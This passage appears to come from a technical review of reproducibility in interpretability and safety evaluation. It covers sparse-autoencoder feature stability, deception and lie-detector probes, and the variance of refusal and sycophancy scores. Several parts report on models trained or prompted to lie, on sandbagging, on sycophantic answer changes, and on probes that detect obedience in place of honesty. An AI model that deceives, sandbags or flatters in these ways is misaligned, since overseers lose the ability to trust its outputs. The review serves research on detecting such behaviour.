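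Dictionary size has no consistent effect on whether features recur. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. In their main GPT-2 set-up, longer training reduced this share at first, but it then levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens.

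Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable. So the stability of features from the trained GPT-2 depends on what the model learned, not just on its architecture or how the SAEs were trained.

### What the unstable features contribute

To test whether unstable features can be ignored, Gerasimov and colleagues masked features by setting their strengths to zero before the SAE rebuilt the activation. They measured the drop in explained variance. They also fed the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

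Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To make the comparison fair, the team masked four unstable features for every stable one, which more than offsets the difference in frequency. Masking the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. An automatic labelling system described many unstable features by spelling, such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words". It more often described stable features by use or meaning, such as the phrase "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

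These measures are averages over ordinary text and randomly chosen features. An unstable feature might matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active, and neither measure would show it. This matters to someone studying how the model responds to a rare kind of dangerous request. Some features that fail to recur are also easy to interpret. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so an analyst with only the second SAE would have missed it.

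### The same plane with different axes

A feature can fail to recur even when two SAEs have found the same structure in the activations. For example, part of an activation might vary within a plane, with the data spread evenly in every direction. One SAE could cover this plane with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature would then be 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would match.

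But both dictionaries describe the plane perfectly. The first SAE represents the point one unit along the 0-degree line with one feature at strength 1. The second needs two features, at 60 and 300 degrees, each at strength 1:

$$(1,\,0) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The reverse is true for a point along the 60-degree line. When the data are evenly spread, the two dictionaries are equally accurate and equally sparse, so the initial weights determine which one training produces. The dictionary is therefore non-identifiable within this part of the activation space. If the data clustered along the lines at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first dictionary would be sparser and training would tend to produce it.

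The match rate in this example can also depend heavily on the threshold. If each run's three axes were rotated by a random amount, a given feature would have a match in 76% of other runs at a threshold of 0.7 and in 43% at 0.9, even though no direction in the plane is special.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. They made 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane, and summed eight of them to make each activation. SAEs trained on these data recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Features corresponding to the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the space they covered was more similar across seeds than expected by chance. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, because twenty directions spread around a plane would nearly always have a neighbour within 46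 degrees. The learned features must have bunched together or leaned out of the plane.

In GPT-2, the evidence for a shared subspace is suggestive. The unstable features occupy about 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. That is fewer, but still far more than the two in a plane. The directions that best summarise the unstable features of one run summarise those of another almost as well, though even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the variance. Better evidence that unstable features tend to appear in the same region of activation space each time comes from a simple classifier trained to tell them from the rest by their direction. It worked about as well on a different run as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score of around 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises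 from a choice of axes.

They also tried to build a more stable dictionary by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly training the result on about two million tokens. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, and it did slightly better on two of four standard tests and slightly worse on the other two. The reconstruction result is more informative than the dictionary's stability, which is expected because its features were selected for recurring across runs. The brief training also moved some of the selected features towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The method requires the analyst to train several SAEs to get one.

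### Whether features ought to be consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure how consistent their SAE features are and treat consistency as an essential standard. If features change from run to run, other teams cannot reproduce a finding about a particular feature, and each new dictionary has to be labelled from scratch. Consistency matters even more when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders can't check the features against the data. A feature that appears in every run is at least less likely to be an accident of initialisation. Song, Muhamed and colleagues add that many uses of SAEs, such as steering a model or removing a bias, already assume that the features are well defined.

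They also think that consistency is achievable. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached about 0.80 on their measure, the average absolute cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. This is compatible with the lower percentages from the other studies. An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a partner at 0.80, so all of them pass a threshold of 0.7, or that three-quarters of the features match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2. The reappearance rates for GPT-2 look more like the second case.

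Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem. If an SAE uses at most $k$ of its $d$ features at a time, reconstructs the data perfectly, and never gives two different sparse codes the same reconstruction, then enough data will determine its features completely, apart from their order and scale. The number of activations that the theorem uses is

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2.$$

In their toy test, with 16 true features and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 activations. With only 50,000, the TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. For a dictionary the size of Gerasimov and colleagues', the formula gives about $10^{363}$. Far fewer activations may be enough for uniqueness, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for any real SAE.

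The toy result also conflicts with results from real models, where standard SAEs were more stable than TopK ones. A likely reason is that Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAEs the correct number of features and the correct $k$. Nobody knows the correct values for a language model, or whether correct values exist.

Paulo and Belrose think researchers should stop expecting an SAE to find a model's own list of features. They see a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of many ways to divide them up. For example, an engineer who finds a feature that detects flattery can save that direction and test it on new conversations. If it detects flattery there too, then on this view it doesn't matter that an SAE trained with another seed would have split flattery into two features.

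That reply covers claims about features an analyst has found and tested, but not claims that a feature is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model so that they could check, for instance, that it will never lie. If a third of a dictionary's features appear in none of eight other dictionaries, failing to find a deception feature in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model does not represent deception. Song and colleagues' standard is therefore most important for claims that a list is complete and for claims about what can be learned about the model from a particular feature. It matters less to someone using a feature as a detector, who mainly needs to know its error rate.

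In one case outside language models, features barely recurred across training runs. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, trained SAEs on a network that designs molecules. The SAEs reconstructed the network's activations very accurately, and in a single run they had separate features for iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine. But when the team compared dictionaries from different seeds, the average best match had a cosine similarity of 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. Only ten of the 1,024 features (about 1%) had a match above 0.7. No random pair reached that level, so a few features did recur.

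This result is far worse than those for language models. One possible reason is that these SAEs were trained on only 32,054 molecules, while each of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs was trained on a billion tokens. Another is that the molecule SAEs used 64 of their 1,024 features at a time, a much larger fraction than in the GPT-2 dictionaries, which gave them more ways to combine features into the same activation.

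### Labels and scores that change

Even if a feature recurs, a reader learns about it only through its label. Matched features tend to get similar labels. In Paulo and Belrose's two Pythia dictionaries, for example, both features in a pair with a similarity of 0.97 got labels about adverbs of frequency, such as "often". But automatic labelling also depends on judgement calls, which can change a label or its score even when the feature stays the same.

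van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much. One language model, the explainer, writes the labels. Another model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature will be active, and the label gets a high score if the predictions are right. The team used four ways of scoring:

- simulation, in which the scorer predicts how active the feature is, and the score is the correlation with its actual activity;
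- detection, in which the scorer picks out the passages that activate the feature;
- fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether highlighted words are the ones that activate it;
- purity, which measures whether the passages with the strongest activity fit the label.

The study tested around 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. It varied one factor at a time, using four collections of text, five random draws of example passages, two explainers, three paraphrases of each label and three types of SAE. The table shows how much of the resulting variance came from each of these sources, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

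| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 38%, 39% | 60%, 46% | 48%, 29% | 24%, 23% |
| Draw of example passages | 50%, 47% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 8% | 63%, 62% |
| Explainer | 5%, 5% | 11%, 9% | 11%, 6% | 7%, 9% |
| Paraphrase of the label | 4%, 5% | 8%, 13% | 29%, 57% | 7%, 5% |
| Type of SAE | 2%, 3% | 1%, 15% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 1% |

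Researchers often use these scores to compare types of SAE, but SAE type has the smallest share of the variation in most columns. A difference in score between two papers could therefore easily come from the text or the passages. Fuzzing is sensitive even to paraphrasing a label, which leaves its meaning unchanged. The shares in each column add up to about 100% without including real differences between features, so they can be used to rank the sources of variation but not to tell how much of a score is noise.

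Some of the variation is also legitimate, since a feature may behave differently in computer code than in encyclopedia articles, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. Drawing new passages from the same collection is a cleaner test of stability because it should not change what a score measures.

Even so, the large shares for draws probably overstate the effect of ordinary random sampling. The average simulation score for Pythia was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. Differences between independent random draws would largely average out over more than 200 features, so something must have shifted the scores of many features together. The five draws also ranked in the same order for Apertus as for Pythia. Perhaps each draw took passages from the same positions in every feature's list of strongest activations.

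The feature rankings also changed between draws, which would not happen if a shift affected all features equally. In both models, the ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict, which for a pool of this size means less than one shared feature on average. A researcher who uses these scores to pick the ten most interpretable features for closer study may be choosing almost at random.

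The explainer's description of feature 13746 in the Pythia dictionary changed from draw to draw. On one draw, it said the feature responds to sections of academic papers, such as abstracts, and on another, to technical questions and discussions, often from forums. The other three draws gave broader descriptions of formal or technical writing. The simulation score ranged from −0.32 to 0.71 across the five draws. All five labels concern technical text, but a reader who saw only one of the first two would get a wrong idea of how specific the feature is.

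Labels can also stay the same while their scores change, so checking only that labels agree can miss a problem with the scores. Feature 2208 got nearly identical labels on all five draws, each about algebra or equations. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Ranking the draws by this feature's simulation score gives almost the same order as ranking them by the average for all features, so much of the range probably came from whatever shifted the draws as a whole.

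van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation over several draws before using the scores to compare SAEs. They suggest two minimum standards. At least half the variance in scores should come from stable differences between features, and the overlap between the top-ranked features should be at least twice what chance would give. The second standard is very lenient. With about 240 features, two lists of ten could pass it while sharing, on average, fewer than one feature. Five shared features out of ten would be about 16 times chance. Their results also come from one scorer and one layer in each model, so other labelling systems may be more stable or less.

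## Whether probe results carry over to other data and prompts

Researchers label an SAE's features after training it, but with a probe they first choose a property, such as whether a statement is true, and then fit a direction to labelled examples of it. That direction may track something that happened to go with the property in those examples rather than the property itself. This matters for probes of truth, lying and deception because developers hope to use them as lie detectors, which must work on lies that the developers never collected.

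### Many directions fit the training data

Most of these probes are logistic regressions. The probe gives example $i$, whose activation is $h_i$, the score $s_i = \theta \cdot h_i + b$. If $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, fitting the probe to $N$ examples means finding the weights $\theta$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln(1+e^{-y_i s_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

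The first term is small when the score is clearly positive for true statements and clearly negative for false ones. The second term keeps the weights small, and the analyst chooses its strength, $\lambda$.

The examples alone don't determine $\theta$. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, had about 1,200 statements for most of the kinds of truth they studied, while each activation in their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, has 8,192 numbers. That leaves nearly 7,000 independent directions at right angles to every training activation. Adding any of them to $\theta$ changes no training score but may change the scores on new text. The software returns a single $\theta$ because the penalty selects the shortest of those that give the same training scores.

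A worse problem arises along directions where the training activations do vary. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 2 if the statement obeys the user's instructions and −2 if it doesn't. If every true statement in the training set obeys instructions and every false one doesn't, the activations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the fitted probe gives the second number twice the weight of the first. On true statements that break an instruction, (1, −2), its score is proportional to 1 − 4 = −3. On false statements that obey one, (−1, 2), it is proportional to −1 + 4 = 3. The probe therefore ranks all of these false statements above the true ones, although the first number still separates them perfectly.

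The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The probe in this example has an AUROC of 1 on the training data and 0 on the new data.

### Choices that look harmless on familiar data

Probe settings that perform similarly on data like the training data can differ much more on other data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes, mostly small neural networks, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They scored the probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On familiar data, probes that averaged activations over the whole response scored 0.58, and probes that used only its last token scored 0.57. On a task different from the training task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09. Using activations from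 the last layer instead of the middle one lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.52 on familiar data, but from 0.25 to −0.05 on a different task.

The choice of layer can reverse a result. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested probes on cases where Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knew. The same method gave an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. The layer-40 probe still detected none of the 139 lies when the team set its threshold to flag only 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. AUROC measures ranking, so it can be high even when every lie scores below the threshold.

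Changing the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, can improve a probe's performance on one model and worsen it on another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe trained on bare statements with one trained on the same statements in chat format and read at the end of the turn. On lies told in role-play, the chat version raised AUROC from 0.628 to 0.899 for Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 0.840 to 0.735 for Gemma 3 27B.

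Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B to estimate how much several choices affect the results. Each probe learned to distinguish activations from the same facts under an honest and a deceptive prompt. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. When the team repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. The small share for layers is weak evidence that the choice of layer matters little, because the team compared only three layers and included control prompts with no deception, which may have increased the prompts' share.

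Few studies have varied only the random seed. The seed hardly matters for a penalised logistic regression, which has a single best solution, unless it also decides which examples go into the training set. It matters more for neural probes because it sets their initial weights. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports a standard deviation in AUROC of at most 0.017 over five training seeds, with the test set held fixed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.002 over three seeds for a dishonesty probe, but the average AUROC was 0.996, which left little room to vary.

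*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 100 initialisation seeds for each probe design. Picking the best seed on validation data instead of the median one typically lowered the test loss by 0.003, while the best design's test loss was 0.039 lower than that of a simple linear probe.

Stacey and colleagues found that the choice of training seed matters more as the data become less familiar, although the results above suggest that it matters little. For a last-layer probe on one set of science questions, the standard deviation over five seeds rose from 0.03 on familiar data to 0.18 when the probe was trained on other tasks. After that training on other tasks, the one seed they had first used gave −0.33, while the average of all five was −0.02.

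### Separate truths or a shared one

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that each task has its own truth direction. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading, biology and maths. On each dataset, they trained a probe to tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most probes transferred badly to other datasets. The exceptions were similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions. A probe trained on six tasks did not work well on the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the six separate probes.

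Ying and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than chance (about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth. Much of that reversal comes from the labels, because a probe that detected only literal falsehood would have learned them backwards and scored 0. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

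The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also trained a single probe on all seven of their tasks, and it did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. In both studies, then, a single direction worked in every domain tested as long as the training data included all of those domains. Azizian and colleagues point out that adding up their seven separate probes worked about as well as joint training, as expected if the directions are nearly perpendicular and don't interfere. A direction that works in every domain may therefore be a sum of specialised ones. Ying and colleagues accept that possibility, and they propose that general and specialised directions coexist.

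The studies also disagree partly because their designs differ. Judging whether a statement is true is a different task from judging whether the model's own answer is correct, since a model can be wrong without any internal sign of it. Azizian and colleagues probed a late layer at a single token, at or near the end of the answer, and Stacey and colleagues later found that probes with such settings transfer poorly. Ying and colleagues chose their layer and probe type by how well the probes transferred among their five kinds of truth, so they probably overstate that transfer.

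### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

In the two-number example, the first number is a general truth direction, but the probe doesn't find it. Failed transfer shows that the fitted direction doesn't generalise, but a better one may exist in the same activations.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to detect deception in role-play. When they tested it on a scenario in which the model reports to its manager after insider trading, the AUROC was 0.706. They then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and searched the top 100 for the subset that transferred best. A probe trained on the same examples but using only about 15 components reached an AUROC of about 0.93. On sandbagging, where a model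 deliberately underperforms, selecting components raised the AUROC from 0.606 to about 0.83.

The search used labelled examples from the target scenario, so it proves that a better direction exists but not how to find one for an unfamiliar kind of lie. When a language model picked the components from their descriptions, without target data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

### Eight lie detectors and a role-playing model

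von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its default assistant. Someone could reasonably argue that an actor in character isn't lying, but users would read the same falsehood either way.

Most of the probes did well at first, but the true replies all came from the default assistant and the false ones from a character, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the system prompt. The team therefore placed both replies after the character's prompt. In a separate test, the correct answer disobeyed the prompt. The prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank a correct sum in round brackets above a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of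 the earlier probes and a new one the team built.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
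| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column looks like the two-number example. In ordinary training data, honest answers also tend to be obedient, and these probes seem to have learned to detect obedience instead of honesty. The new probe's perfect score there is unsurprising because its training data was built to make truth and obedience conflict. Its 0.976 under the character prompts is better evidence, since its training data included no such characters.

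A probe can pass tests for known confounders and still fail under other prompts. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the obedience test and on two similar tests, but only 0.171 under the character prompts. Something those tests don't cover must have caused the low score, and the team does not know what it was.

### Two properties that coincide in training

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the extreme case, in which two properties agree on every training example. In his game, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit is therefore always the required answer. If an analyst trains a truth probe only on those conversations, its labels are identical to those of a required-answer probe, so the two are the same probe.

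With rivals, the two sets of labels are exact opposites, so for any probe fitted on allies

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1.$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on ally data had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer across three training seeds of the language model. A probe trained on both ally and rival data scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

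The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model nobody has caught lying. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. Copying is a harder explanation to support when the model has to work out the bit itself. In a test where an instructed version of the model did this by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers.

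When the labels for two properties coincide, a probe may follow either one. Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare prompts or models often fit a new probe for each one. If the scores differ, either the model's activations have changed or the fitting procedure has found a different direction. Jayabahu separated these explanations by also using a frozen probe, fitted under one prompt and applied unchanged to 14 others, on Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to deceive rivals. On the rival conversations, refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 for truth, and the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate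 on held-out conversations with allies.

Jayabahu recommends reporting results from a frozen probe alongside those from refitted probes before attributing any difference to the model. His comparison also helps interpret the 70.6% reported by Natarajan and colleagues. They tested all their probes on the same data, so the figure reflects how the fitted direction changes with the training prompts, not whether the model represents deception differently.

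A frozen probe isn't always a better guide than a refitted one, because it can fail when the information is still present but relates differently to the activations. A probe that Jayabahu trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Stacey and colleagues saw something similar with linear probes, which failed to transfer between datasets but still worked when fitted separately to each one.

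Refitting a probe on the new data doesn't always help. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, using unusual word order or translating them, then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. On simple facts, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but their scores fell as the text became less like ordinary training text. The model's representation of truth seems to weaken on such text, so choosing a better probe direction would not fully solve the problem.

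### Directions built without labelled lies

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using no labelled lies. The team had models play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference as a "persona direction". They tested it on a benchmark of lies the models produced themselves. On Llama 3.3 70B, its average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others.

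Its success on denials of knowledge depended on wording. Another version contrasted characters who deny knowledge they have with honest ones, who either admit real ignorance or give the answer. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials. To remove differences in wording, the team looked only at replies that read "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. None of the three main persona directions scored above the range covering 95% of random directions, which reached 0.733. Random directions can score that high presumably because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a direction that responds to topic can partly separate them.

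The team also built a "knowledge direction" from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. The table compares this direction with the persona direction across models. The second column counts the depths, out of 16, at which the persona direction beat the ordinary probes. The last two columns use replies with identical or nearly identical wording.

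| Model | Persona direction's lead at the middle layer | Depths at which it leads | Knowledge direction, same wording | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.184 | 16 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +0.094 | 9 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.175 | 7 | 0.585 | 0.622 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.106 | 6 | 0.602 | 0.584 |

Persona directions therefore transfer better at every depth in one model, but at fewer than half the depths in two others. The knowledge direction clearly beats chance on Llama and Mistral but only narrowly on Qwen, and the Gemma test included only 34 lies. With cut-offs set to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors caught half the lies on any model.

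### What a probe result supports

The claim that holds up best is that a probe can detect a property from a model's activations on data similar to the probe's training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes within each of ten deception datasets, and the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. Their standard probe, trained on simple facts with one generic pair of prompts, had an average AUC of 0.689 across the ten datasets.

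Calling a probe "the model's lie detector" implies that its direction works on new kinds of lies and tracks lying rather than obedience or wording. Like "the circuit", the phrase also suggests that there is only one, but Ying and colleagues extracted five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked well across all their domains. A probe's weights can also depend on an arbitrary setting, such as the penalty strength used in training. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a logistic-regression truth probe kept a training accuracy of at least 98% at every penalty strength tried, but the researchers left it out of their main analysis because they wanted a direction that didn't depend on such a setting.

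Interventions give only weak evidence that models use these directions themselves. Jayabahu added the direction from his perfect truth probe to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, but at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. Ying and colleagues found that pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations along their general truth direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while most of the specialised directions slightly increased it.

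Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Choosing the best of their deception-specific prompts for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they picked those prompts after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose a prompt in advance, and the probe might still miss a kind of lie that nobody had thought of.

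## How safety scores vary with sampling, wording and grading

Changing a behavioural evaluation can change a model's score, the ranking of several models, or the conclusion someone draws from the scores. Suppose model A refuses 85% of harmful requests and model B refuses 80%, and a developer requires at least 75%. If a stricter grader lowers both scores by seven percentage points, the ranking stays the same but B fails. If only A's score drops by seven points, B ranks above A and both models still pass.

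### Asking the same question again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of requests whose replies did not all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate was 7.8% across the five seeds at temperature 0, 19.4% across the five seeds at temperature 1, and 24.9% across all 20 replies.

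This flip rate rises with the number of replies, unlike the pairwise rate that Mahale used for circuits. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, two replies will differ 9.5% of the time. A set of five replies will include both compliance and refusal about 23% of the time, and a set of 20 about 64% of the time. Flip rates are therefore not comparable between studies that use different numbers of replies.

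At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, so nothing should flip. Larsen thinks the likely cause of the flips is arithmetic on the graphics processor. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then change too. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

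Some of the flips came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of them, so it caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would have given mixed labels on about 50 of the 876, more than half the number that flipped. Llama gave five identical replies to 643 requests, and only one received mixed labels, so nearly all of Llama's flips probably reflect real changes in the text.

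Temperature also changed which model looked most consistent. Llama had the second-lowest flip rate at temperature 0 (5.1%) and the highest at temperature 1 (23.6%).

### What a majority vote can fix

An evaluator can ask several times and keep the most common label. If a model gives its usual label to a request with probability $q$, and there are only two labels, the chance that the majority of $n$ replies (with $n$ odd) shows the usual label is

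$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}.$$

With $q = 0.9$, a single reply is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three replies 97% and a vote of five 99%. With $q = 0.6$, the figures are 60%, 65% and 68%, and reaching 95% takes about 65 replies. Voting therefore helps mostly with requests where the replies already largely agree.

In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time, three replies 95.1% and ten replies 97.8%. Three replies would have reached about 98% if every request had had the same 92.5% chance of a typical reply, but the errors were concentrated in a small number of borderline requests. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, while none of the self-harm requests fell below the study's stability threshold. At a fixed temperature, a single reply matched the five-seed majority 98.7%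 of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly inflated because the single reply is one of the five.

The majority label shows what a model usually does, which may be the wrong thing to measure. A model that refuses three times in five is labelled as refusing, but a user who keeps asking will soon get the harmful answer. At least one reply fully complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. In half of those, the expected number of attempts before the model complied was two or fewer. A test of this size would miss most rarer failures, since 20 replies have only a 2% chance of including a failure that happens once in a thousand replies. *Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2025) proposes reporting the average harm in, for example, the worst 5% of replies alongside the overall mean.

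Across a whole benchmark, the flips largely cancel out. If a fifth of the 876 requests each had an 80% chance of a refusal and the rest never changed, the overall refusal rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. With so many requests, different seeds seem unlikely to change evaluators' conclusions about a model's overall rate unless it is very close to a pass mark, although Larsen warns that they could lead to contradictory conclusions about the same model.

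The choice of prompts is a larger source of error, especially on small benchmarks. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found published evaluations with as few as 40 prompts. Even if the model always gives the same reply to a prompt, an attack that succeeds on half of 150 prompts has a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 58%. They also object to the usual practice of testing at temperature 0, because chatbots normally run with some randomness. Such tests are more repeatable, but they measure the model in a set-up that few users have.

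### Two ways to disagree with a model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers often measure it by having the model answer a question, adding a message in which the user disagrees, and counting how often the model changes its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026) varied that message in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They had eleven commercial models judge whether someone's action was wrong or acceptable in 240 short moral stories. They measured a message's effect as the share of replays in which the model changed sides, minus the share in an otherwise identical conversation without the message.

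Some messages stated the opposite opinion, with varying confidence, while others disputed the answer without proposing another. Across ten of the models, rankings were similar from one opinion message to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Rankings were also similar from one dispute message to another, at 0.88. But the average correlation between rankings from opinion messages and rankings from dispute messages was −0.01.

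GPT-5 mini, for example, changed sides 38 points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, the largest effect of any model, but only 5 points more often under a mild dispute. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points with the opinion and 22 with the dispute. Two laboratories could therefore rank the same models carefully and still disagree about which is the most sycophantic, because one tested with opinions and the other with disputes.

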